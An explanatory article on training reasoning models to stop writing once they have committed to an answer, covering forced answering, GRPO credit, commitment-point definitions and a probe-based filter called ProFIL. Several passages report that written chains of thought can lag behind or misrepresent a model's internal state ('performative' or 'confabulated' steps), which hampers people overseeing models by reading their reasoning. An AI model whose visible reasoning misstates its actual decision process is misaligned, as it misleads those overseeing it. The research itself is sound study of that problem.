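# Training language models to stop reasoning once they have committed to an answer: filters and penalties in reinforcement learning

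## Why reasoning models keep writing after they have an answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way often keep writing after their text contains enough to determine the answer. Some newer training methods try to find that point and remove the credit for the text after it.

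Parekh (2026), in *Drop the Act*, gives an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the correct answer by step 5 of its chain of thought, but wrote six more steps elaborating on the solution before giving that same answer. Parekh trained a second copy with ProFIL, a filter that withholds credit from chains like this one. On the same question, that copy also answered correctly, but stopped once it had the answer. Parekh picked the example at random from rollouts with a lot of surplus text, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

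### Forced answering

The usual test of whether the model has the answer at step 5 is forced answering, which cuts off the chain of thought at that step and makes the model answer immediately. Parekh's prompt for this begins "Stop reasoning now." The commitment point is the first step at which the forced answer is correct, and every later step is a post-commitment step.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the technique as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model multiple-choice questions from eight test sets and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain after every sentence, starting from an empty chain, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing early, the model wrote the remaining sentences after its conclusion was fixed. The results depended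 heavily on the task. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

The chains in that experiment averaged four sentences, while those in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) averaged from about 20 to 60 or 70 steps on competition maths, depending on the model. Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the early answer matched the model's own final answer, right or wrong, whereas Parekh and Zhai and colleagues test whether it is correct. Their commitment point therefore depends on an answer key, and a chain that never yields the correct answer doesn't have one.

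In between, other researchers reused and adapted the test. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used it within the month to compare ways of prompting for reasoning. *LIFT* (2025) replaced the yes-or-no outcome with a number, the log-probability of the answer given the whole chain minus its log-probability given only the steps before step i. A value near zero means that the earlier steps had already determined the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answering to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), and compared it with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

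### How training hands out credit

A rollout is one complete sampled response, including the reasoning and the answer. A verifier is an automatic check that gives the rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For GSM8K, the verifier compares the final answer with the stored answer. For programming problems, it runs the code against test cases.

The training algorithm in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second network to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with each other. It samples a group of them for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes for rollout i an advantage:

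A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full objective also clips large updates and penalises drift from a reference model. The original experiments used rewards from a learned scoring model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version with the same formula that takes r_i from a 0-or-1 verifier instead.

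If 4 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only 2 of the 8 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58, so correct rollouts get more when they are rarer. If all 8 are correct, every reward equals the mean, so each rollout gets 0 and the group doesn't change the model.

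GRPO then assigns the rollout's advantage to every token in it, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. Suppose Parekh's example is one of the 4 correct rollouts. The tokens of the first five steps, which solve the problem, get +1, and so do the tokens of the six steps after that. The update therefore makes the model more likely to write both the solution and the elaboration, given what precedes each. A correct rollout that stopped at step 5 would also get +1 on every token, including the one that ends the reasoning. After step 5, one rollout makes stopping more likely and the other makes continuing more likely, and the reward favours neither.

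*DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer-grained way to assign credit, in which a separate model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This variant did better in the paper's tests, but it doesn't help much with text written after the model has committed to an answer. Scoring models of this kind rate whether a step is correct, and as Parekh points out, a step can be correct and still come after commitment.

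The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the loss by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this makes the update favour short rollouts among the correct ones, because each token gets a weight of 1/200 in a 200-token rollout but only 1/800 in an 800-token one. Among incorrect rollouts, the long ones get a weaker penalty per token, so the model drifts towards length when it is wrong. The loss can therefore favour certain lengths even where the reward does not, and for correct rollouts this discourages surplus text. The effect may be small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges it minor within a single GRPO step, because correct and incorrect rollouts roughly balance. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now weight every token in the group equally instead of dividing by each rollout's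 own length.

### What a length-blind reward permits

Zhai and colleagues try to prove something stronger, namely that a reward which ignores length makes overlong reasoning optimal. Their model is simple. A problem needs K units of progress. At each step the policy (the model under training) takes one of three actions:

- ADVANCE attempts real progress. It succeeds with probability p, independently each time, and a success adds one unit.
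- IDLE writes something that makes no progress, such as a restatement or another check.
- STOP ends the chain and gives the answer.

The reward is 1 if at least K attempts have succeeded by the time the policy stops, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the expected number of steps. A length-blind reward corresponds to λ = 0.

One of their DeepSeek-R1 chains, on the domain of log x², illustrates IDLE. The first of its 86 steps contains enough to give the correct answer. The other 85 derive the same result in about a dozen ways, consider whether "log" means base ten, try a different reading of the notation, and return to the first answer.

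Theorem 1 states that no policy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal when λ = 0. The proof takes any such policy and lets M be the number of attempts it makes before stopping. All M attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^M, which is above zero, so the policy sometimes gets no reward. A second policy copies the first, except that wherever the first would stop with fewer than K successes, it keeps attempting until it has K. The second policy succeeds with probability 1, so the first was not optimal.

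The error is in the term (1 − p)^M, which assumes that the number of attempts does not depend on their outcomes. In the model, the policy can choose each action based on the trajectory so far, and the second policy in the proof does this by counting its successes. That policy is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. In addition to the first policy's steps, it needs at most K more successes, which take an average of 1/p attempts each, so its expected length is also finite, and it earns the full reward. The simplest counterexample is a policy that makes attempts until it has K successes and then stops. With K = 3 and p = 1/2, this takes six attempts on average.

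If a policy cannot detect whether its attempts worked, when it stops cannot depend on their success. Another attempt then always raises the chance of reward, and a reward that ignores length does not penalise it. A model that has produced the correct answer but has no answer key to confirm it is in roughly this position, which probably explains some of the checking in long chains. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost only in responses where their probes also registered a large shift in the predicted answer.

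With λ = 0, a policy that can tell when it has reached K successes has no incentive to stop there. In the example with K = 3, it gets reward 1 whether it stops right after its third success or writes 20 IDLE steps before stopping. With λ = 0.01, those 20 steps would lower its reward by 0.2.

The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages text written after the model has committed to an answer. Zhai and colleagues' argument does not support their broader conclusion that no reasoning model should train on a purely outcome-based reward. Their theoretical model also has no action that loses progress, whereas a real model can abandon a correct answer as it keeps reasoning. (In their data, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on competition maths peaks at 93.3% among fairly short responses and is 44.4% in the longest tenth, though harder problems also draw longer responses.) The reward's neutrality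 explains why ordinary training has no particular tendency to remove the extra text, and why a developer who wants it gone has to change the reward or the advantage. It does not explain where the text comes from, for which Zhai and colleagues cite work that traces reflective habits to pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning.

### Three senses of faithfulness

The case for removing post-commitment text usually appeals to faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues adopt a definition in which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". In work on post-commitment text, the word covers three properties. Temporal faithfulness means the writing stops once the answer is settled. Logical faithfulness means the written steps entail the answer. Causal faithfulness means those steps produced the answer.

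A chain of thought can easily be logically faithful without being temporally faithful, or the reverse. Suppose a model is asked whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One chain writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), concludes that the sum is even, and then repeats the same algebra twice with new letters. It is logically faithful because the proof is valid, but temporally unfaithful because it continues after the proof is complete. Another chain observes that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, declares the claim true and stops. It ends on time, but two examples don't prove the claim. A verifier that checks only the final "yes" gives both chains a reward of 1.

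Neither text shows whether the reasoning caused the answer. The model may have learned the fact in pretraining and been able to answer "yes" without a chain of thought. Testing for cause requires altering the reasoning and observing the answer. In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. Their eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as they had under truncation.

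Forced answering bears most directly on the temporal sense. Parekh accepts that the test finds when a correct answer can be extracted, but not whether the visible reasoning entails or caused that answer. Lanham and colleagues had already warned that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and that reasoning written before it can be unfaithful, although they think the latter has fewer ways to be unfaithful. A training method that acts on the commitment point therefore needs separate evidence for any claim about the logical or causal sense.

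### Why change this in training

People read chains of thought to oversee models, hoping, as Boppana and colleagues put it, to find malicious intentions or flawed logic and respond. Text written after a model has committed to an answer makes this harder because it reads as if the model were still deciding. To measure the problem, they compared forced answering with a second language model that read the same partial chains and judged whether the first had reached an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam-style questions that mostly call for recall, forced answering recovered the final answer well before the second model could find it in the text. An overseer who reads only the text is therefore at the greatest disadvantage on these easier questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two methods' success rose together, so the written steps tracked the model's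 progress much better.

The other reason to stop early is that every token takes computing time. Parekh adds that surplus steps feed misleading signals into models trained to score reasoning step by step. Boppana and colleagues stopped generation as soon as a probe predicted the answer with high confidence, which saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy.

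That result also weakens the case for retraining somewhat, because the savings came without changing the model's weights. However, a probe has to run alongside every response for as long as the model is in use. Parekh argues for training because its effects last, whereas interventions at the time of use leave the weights unchanged, so the behaviour returns on the next call.

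## Finding the point of commitment

To withhold credit for post-commitment steps, a training method must first identify where they begin in each rollout. Forced answering produces one answer per step, and researchers have derived a single commitment point from these answers in several ways. On the same chain, one definition can put the point near the beginning and another near the end.

### Forced answering step by step

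Parekh splits a chain of thought into T steps at natural breaks in the text. To force an answer at the end of each step, Parekh appends an instruction to put the answer inside a box, mathematical markup that a program can find easily. The model then writes up to 64 more tokens, always taking the most probable next one (greedy decoding), and a program compares the result with the answer key.

The comparison depends on the task. For GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, a program puts the number or answer letter into a standard format and looks for a match. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it runs the forced code and accepts it if it passes more than half of the tests, so a chain can count as committed even if its code fails four tests in ten. For ToolUse, a set of tasks in which the model calls external tools, Parekh first looks for a completed tool call and uses forced answering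 only if there isn't one. The rule as stated doesn't require that call to be the right one.

Write F(x, y_1:t) for the forced answer to question x after the first t steps of chain y, and a* for the correct answer. The commitment point is

c = min { t : F(x, y_1:t) = a* }

and Parekh measures the share of the chain that follows it as

ratio = (T − c) / max(T − 1, 1)

The numerator counts the post-commitment steps. At most T − 1 steps can follow the first one, so the ratio ranges from 0, when the correct answer becomes available only at the last step, to 1, when it is available after the first. The "max" avoids dividing by zero when a chain has a single step. The GSM8K chain from the previous section has 11 steps, six of them after the correct answer becomes available at step 5, so it scores 6/10 = 0.6.

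Parekh sets the ratio to zero by convention for a chain that never yields the correct answer. A chain that repeats itself for fifty steps without solving the problem therefore gets the same score as one that stops as soon as it succeeds. Parekh acknowledges that a zero for an unsolved problem can come from either a genuine search or a repetition loop. An average of these ratios means little without the model's accuracy, since a model could lower its average by solving fewer problems.

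At the other extreme, a model that could have answered from the question alone has c = 1 and a ratio of 1, because the count starts at step 1. The easiest questions will tend to produce the highest scores.

Testing every step of every rollout during training would be slow. Parekh instead runs the procedure once on a batch of chains, labels each step after c with a 1 and the rest with a 0, and trains a probe to predict the labels.

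### Other definitions

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the commitment point as the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer never changes. This definition doesn't require an answer key, so a reasoning chain that settles on a wrong answer also has a commitment point. Finding the point requires the complete chain, because a later change of preference would move it.

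Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for a jump in the model's confidence. They force an answer after each sentence i and record p_i, the probability the model gives its top answer at that point. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise, p_i − p_(i−1). They read the probability from the answer's first token, so they discard chains in which two different answers start with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. Like Lanham and colleagues, they compare forced answers with the model's final answer.

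A third option is to search the text for the correct answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) does this to record whether the chain has stated the answer by a given step. The search takes no extra runs of the model, but it can match a number that isn't being given as the answer, such as an intermediate quantity that happens to equal it.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. The question is, "Three boxes hold four pens each, and there are three more pens in the drawer. How many pens are there?" The correct answer is 15.

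| Step | What the model writes | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three boxes of four pens make 12. | 12 |
| 2 | There are also three pens in the drawer. | 15 |
| 3 | Perhaps those three came out of the boxes. | 12 |
| 4 | Then the boxes already account for them. | 12 |
| 5 | But the question says "three more", so they are separate. | 15 |
| 6 | 12 + 3 = 15. | 15 |
| 7 | There are 15 pens in total. | 15 |

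With T = 7, the denominator of the ratio is 6.

| Definition | Commitment point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First correct forced answer | Step 2 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Forced answer stops changing | Step 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Correct answer first written | Step 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The confidence-jump definition needs probabilities as well as answers. If the model's confidence at successive steps were 0.3, 0.4, 0.35, 0.4, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, the largest rise would come at step 5, where the answer also becomes stable. If it were 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, the largest rise would come at step 2, even though the model then abandons that answer. Scalena and colleagues found that forced answers after the boundary almost always matched the final one, so the second pattern is probably rare in their data.

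### Does the first-correct rule preserve self-correction?

Parekh writes that the first-correct rule preserves self-correction "by construction". Everything before the first correct answer falls before the commitment point, including any mistakes and their repair.

One of the two supporting cases is a GSM8K problem about how far outside a dragon's reach a javelin thrower can stand. After step 1, the model has worked out the javelin's range, and its forced answer is 1,200 feet. In step 2 it subtracts the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet, and the forced answer becomes the correct 200 feet. The commitment point is step 2, and only a restatement follows. In the other case, about Post-it notes, the model must solve 80 + x = 243. Its forced answer is 80 at the start, and it first gives the correct 163 six steps later, when it solves the equation.

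The claim holds in both cases, but the model doesn't drop a conclusion it had reached in either one. The 1,200 feet is a correct intermediate result that becomes a wrong answer only because the test interrupts the calculation there. The 80 is a number from the question. Almost any calculation with several steps would give forced answers like these.

The claim fails in the pen example, where the model changes its mind. The first correct forced answer comes at step 2, so steps 3 to 7 all get the label 1 and count as surplus text, including step 5, in which the model catches its own misreading. The rule penalises repairs made after the first correct forced answer but not those made before it. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would give the chain an average score of 5/7, or 0.71, which is above the cut-off of 0.5 that Parekh uses on three of the four tasks. With labels from the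 stable-answer definition, the average would be 2/7, or 0.29, and the chain would pass.

Models sometimes lose correct answers while reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues had a model choose moves on a grid, its preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before settling, and some of those changes were from an optimal move to a worse one. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, identified 29 maths problems on which the open model Qwen3-8B produced the correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. Neither result shows how often chains on Parekh's tasks lose the correct answer and then regain it, which would be the most relevant figure.

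The stable-answer definition sets c to the earliest step from which every forced answer is correct. It would fix the labels without any additional forced answers, because Parekh's method already forces one at every step. However, a single wrong answer near the end of the chain moves c almost to the end, just as a single lucky answer near the beginning moves Parekh's point earlier.

### How much text follows commitment

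Two studies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found similar figures on very different tasks. Okcu and colleagues put the model in a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before each move. They made it choose one of the four directions at 98,310 points in the reasoning behind 1,276 moves, and found that a median of 50.6% of the reasoning came after the preferred direction had stopped changing. For 753 of the moves, they could also identify where the model announced its decision. The forced preference had settled before the announcement in 99.87% of these, by a median of 523 tokens. The commitment points given by the stable and written definitions can therefore be much further apart than the single step in the pen example.

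Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. The largest rise in confidence came 43% to 68% of the way through the tokens, depending on the dataset. For Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, it often came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, so roughly four fifths of the text followed it. They concluded that the model family affects the position more than the task does. They dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so their sample leaves out the chains where post-commitment text is probably most common.

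The two studies disagree about whether commitment is sudden or gradual. In Scalena and colleagues' maths chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the model usually commits at a single sentence. Okcu and colleagues found a gradual process in the grid, where the probability of the eventual move climbed from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The difference may come from the task or from how the chains were selected. Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, and a large total rise leaves more room for a large single one.

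Wang and Zhu report the highest figures, with 52% to 88% of tokens coming after the answer is recoverable. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%, and let the model continue freely from each cut eight times. They count the answer as recoverable at the first cut where at least six of the eight continuations are correct (seven for Qwen3 models with thinking mode off). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the share of tokens after this point ranged from 52% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 75% for Qwen3-32B with it. The figures of 85% to 88% come from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

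These are not shares of text that a model could do without, because a free continuation can contain all the reasoning that the cut removed. On MATH-500, the continuations were about 1.05 times as long as the rest of the original chain, so the model was apparently doing the remaining work again. Eight attempts from scratch also came within 1.4 percentage points of eight continuations from the 10% cut, so the opening of the chain contributed little to accuracy. Under this definition, a model that reliably solves a problem counts as committed almost from the start. The MATH-500 figures therefore reflect the model's reliability more than the amount of surplus text. On GPQA-Diamond, attempts from scratch did 14 to 20 points worse than Wang and Zhu's method of stopping early, so the early text mattered more there.

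Two other studies measure the mismatch between the model's state and its text without giving a share of the chain. Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at some layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked at each step whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the model's state and its text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatch events into overlapping categories, and 58.0% of these events were "confabulated" steps, in which the text continues while the answer's probability barely moves.

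The scores behind the 61.9% average also vary oddly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897. Reasoning habits seem unlikely to change that way with model size, so the measure may also reflect differences in how the models format their answers.

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answering with a second model reading the text by measuring the difference between the rates at which the two accuracies rise along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on the recall questions of MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.334 and 0.185. The contrast between the two benchmarks is therefore much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose written reasoning lagged behind its forced answers on both.

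### Whether the later text affects the answer

The direct test is to cut the text after the boundary and measure whether accuracy drops. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary while the model is writing, and stopped the chain there. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first flagged sentence saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full-chain accuracy. Waiting for five flagged sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting all chains at a fixed fraction of their length did worse, with accuracy falling from 80% to 57%. Most of the text after the boundary was therefore unnecessary for these questions, but it was necessary to wait for several flagged sentences to avoid cutting text that still mattered.

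Their abstract gives a saving of up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy, but their conclusion gives up to 35%. In their results, 55% is the median saving for gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500, where the probe fired too early on 16% of chains and missed the boundary on 25%. The 55% figure is better treated as an upper end than as a typical saving.

Another test corrupts the text without removing it. Scalena and colleagues took chains from gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition, and shifted randomly selected numbers by 1 to 5. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 72% and 27%.

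The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Corrupting the later text left the model with intact reasoning before the boundary. But when the earlier text was corrupted, everything after it was also removed, so the model had no uncorrupted reasoning to use. The model also evidently reads the later text, since 28% of answers changed when half of the numbers in that text were changed.

When Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also report that the model's committed answer never changed during such a step in 314 responses. This is weaker evidence, because they define confabulated steps by how little the answer's probability moves.

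These experiments cover only the text the model actually wrote after committing, and different text could have had a different effect. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the grid reasoning saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the forced choice switched to the inserted move every time. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the choice switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases overall. A settled answer is therefore one that the rest of the chain happened not to change, and a late check that found a real error might still have overturned it. Scalena and colleagues add that later text may serve purposes that forced answering doesn't measure, such as calibrating the model's confidence or supporting later turns of a conversation.

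### When forced answers mislead

Forced answering can miss an answer that the model would reach if left to continue. Wang and Zhu cut reasoning chains from Qwen3-32B, in thinking mode, after 10% of their length. The model could solve about 70% of the MATH-500 problems by continuing freely from the cut, but its forced answers were correct on only 34%. The continuations succeeded and the forced answer failed on 208 of the 500 problems, about three fifths of those the model could solve by continuing.

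The two examples suggest that the gap between forced answers and free continuations can have different causes. One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was still 50 at 80% of the way through the chain. The model seems to have had nearly everything it needed and to have dropped the sign when forced to answer. The other problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)). Here the model may not have finished the calculation, in which case the forced answer accurately reflected its progress and the free continuations finished it.

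Only the first kind is a measurement error, and Wang and Zhu don't separate the two. The gap shrinks from 54 percentage points at the 10% cut to under 5 points at 70%, as one would expect from either kind. Prompts that asked for a boxed answer left gaps of 39 to 45 points, and other prompts left gaps of 56 to 94, so the commitment point depends partly on the prompt's wording. For Parekh's ratio, a miss moves c later and makes the chain look less padded than it is. In the sum of alternating numbers, c would fall in the last fifth of the chain at the earliest.

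Lucky answers cause the opposite error. Wang and Zhu found that 9% to 16% of forced answers were correct on problems they classed as unsolvable for the model. The first-correct rule is especially vulnerable because one lucky answer is enough to trigger it. With four answer options, as on MMLU-Redux, a model that guessed independently at five early steps would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75^5) of choosing the correct letter at least once. Forced answers from neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other, so the real chance is lower.

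A model told to stop may also keep reasoning inside its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that end a chain early by inserting the marker that normally closes the reasoning. They counted how often the model then wrote a second closing marker, a sign that it had kept reasoning. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 23% to 34% of responses from QwQ-32B and 16% to 28% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, depending on the method. Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model stayed below 3%. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model never did this when it closed its reasoning by itself, but it did so in about 40% of responses when the inserted marker removed more than nine tenths of the chain.

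The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning and contained nearly all the uses of "Wait". It also seems to have improved accuracy. When Koh and colleagues increased the 14-billion-parameter model's attention to the inserted marker, most of the continued reasoning stopped, and accuracy on the 99 affected MATH-500 responses fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

A correct forced answer at step t may therefore rest on reasoning that the model did after step t, which would put c too early. Parekh's 64-token limit restricts this but can also put c too late. On GSM8K, the continued reasoning that Koh and colleagues observed had a median length of 216 or 396 tokens, depending on the method, so a model that resumed reasoning in Parekh's test would often run out of tokens before it answered, and the check would record a failure. Parekh trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the same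 distilled family, for which Koh and colleagues give no rates.

Scalena and colleagues end their prompt with an opened answer box, which leaves less room for extra reasoning because the next token has to begin the answer. But when Wang and Zhu used the same kind of prompt, the model answered 50 instead of −50.

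## Filtering whole rollouts with a frozen probe

Training produces too many chains to force an answer at every step of each one. On ToolUse, three passes over 4,046 problems with eight rollouts per problem produce about 97,000 chains. Parekh's ProFIL therefore forces answers only before training, to label steps for a probe. During training, the probe's scores determine which rollouts get credit.

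### Training the probe

The base model is a distilled DeepSeek model before ProFIL changes it. Parekh has it write reasoning chains for one task and, without human annotation, labels each step 1 if it comes after the commitment point and 0 otherwise. Each of the four tasks has its own probe.

The probe's input is the residual stream, a vector for each token that each layer of the network adds to and passes on. Parekh records it at two layers, one near the middle for signs of commitment and a later one for signs of elaboration.

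A step can contain dozens of tokens, and the probe has to turn them into one number. Eight attention heads do this. Each head h has a learned query vector q_h. At every position i, the head compares the query with a key vector k_h,i to decide how much that position counts, and then averages the value vectors v_h,i using those weights. Leaving out a scaling constant:

head_h = Σ_i α_h,i v_h,i, where α_h,i = exp(q_h · k_h,i) / Σ_j exp(q_h · k_h,j)

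The keys and values are learned transformations of the recorded activations. One head could end up putting most of its weight on the token that states a total, and another on a phrase like "let me double-check". A sigmoid gate g_h, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much each head contributes, and a final linear layer with weights w and offset b gives the score:

p = sigmoid(w · Σ_h g_h head_h + b)

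Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) for a step with label y and probe score p. For a step with label 1, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The probe's weights stay fixed after this training.

The design comes from RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards). *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) used this method to train a model to correct its own false claims.

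| Task | Base model | Layers | Held-out AUROC | Threshold τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-8B | 13, 19 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama-8B | 13, 19 | 0.928 | 0.2 |
| ToolUse | Qwen-7B | 14, 21 | 0.976 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-7B | 14, 21 | 0.991 | 0.5 |

### What the AUROC figures mean

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen post-commitment step scores higher than a randomly chosen other step, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The GSM8K probe's AUROC means that it puts about 7.6% of such pairs in the wrong order.

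These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Parekh reports results from the training epoch that scored best on the same held-out steps used to test the probe.

A bigger limitation is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the filter compares an average score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe gave every post-commitment step 0.9 and every other step 0.6. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but every chain would average above the filter's threshold of 0.5, so the filter would reject all of them. RLFR's results suggest the same problem. One of its probes, which detects false claims, had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, but the detection system caught only 56% to 61% of false claims when used with a fixed threshold of 0.7. Some of that gap has other causes, since the probe was then applied to the trained model's activations and to claims that another probe had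 picked out.

The labels also allow shortcuts. Within any chain, the zeros come before the ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting how late a step comes. Across chains, easy questions yield mostly ones and unsolved questions yield only zeros, so a probe could also gain by recognising easy questions. Either shortcut could contribute to a high AUROC, and AUROC is highest on the recall-heavy MMLU-Redux, where recognising easy questions would help most.

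### Commitment in tool use

On ToolUse, the commitment point is normally the first completed tool call. Parekh counts a call as complete when the text contains a structured block naming the tool and its arguments, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning or ends the turn.

Everything after that point counts as surplus. The typical target is a second block of planning after an already sufficient call. But if a chain writes a call with the wrong arguments and then revises it, the revision also counts as surplus under this rule.

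### The update, line by line

With the probe fixed, each training update goes as follows.

1. The policy writes K = 8 rollouts for a prompt.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. A separate, frozen copy of the base model processes the text of each rollout, and the training program records the copy's activations at the two layers.
4. The probe gives each step a score, and the program averages these into one score p̄ for the rollout.
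5. If p̄ is below the threshold τ, the rollout keeps its reward, so r̃ = r. Otherwise r̃ = 0.
6. The program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of r̃ over all eight rollouts.
7. If p̄ is below τ, the rollout's advantage is (r̃ − μ)/σ. Otherwise it is 0.
8. GRPO updates the policy with these advantages in the usual way.

A rollout is flagged if p̄ is at or above τ and kept otherwise. The frozen copy in line 3 runs once over text that the policy has already written and generates nothing, so scoring takes much less compute than forced answering.

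Parekh's abstract mentions only setting a flagged rollout's advantage to zero, but the algorithm also sets its reward to zero. If it zeroed only the reward, the rollout would be treated as a wrong answer. In a group with at least one rewarded rollout, its advantage would be −μ/σ, which is negative, and the update would make all of its tokens less likely, including the ones that solved the problem. Zeroing the advantage prevents this, so the flagged rollout has no direct effect on the update. It still affects the update indirectly, because its zero reward is included in the mean and standard deviation used to compute the other rollouts' advantages.

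The zero advantage applies to incorrect rollouts too. A flagged rollout with a wrong answer therefore escapes the negative advantage it would otherwise get.

Under ordinary GRPO, a correct rollout that stops at step 5 gets the same advantage as one that writes six more steps. Under ProFIL, the longer rollout gets zero advantage if the probe flags it, while the shorter one still gets a positive advantage, provided that the rewards in the group differ. The pressure to stop comes entirely from this difference, since ProFIL doesn't directly make tokens with high probe scores less likely.

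### Labels for steps, decisions for rollouts

The probe is trained on labels for individual steps, but the filter applies to the whole rollout. The earlier GSM8K chain has 11 steps, with the commitment point at step 5. A probe that reproduced the labels exactly would score the first five steps 0 and the last six 1, for an average of 6/11, or 0.55. That is above the GSM8K threshold of 0.5, so the rollout loses all its credit, including the credit for the five steps that solved the problem.

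Now suppose the model had stopped after step 9. The average would be 4/9, or 0.44, and the rollout would keep its reward. All nine steps would then share the same positive advantage, including four that came after the answer was available. For a perfect probe, the condition for keeping a chain of T steps with commitment point c is

(T − c)/T < τ, or equivalently T < c/(1 − τ)

With τ = 0.5, the surplus can be almost as long as the reasoning before it. With the LiveCodeBench threshold of 0.2, a chain that commits at step 5 can have only one more step.

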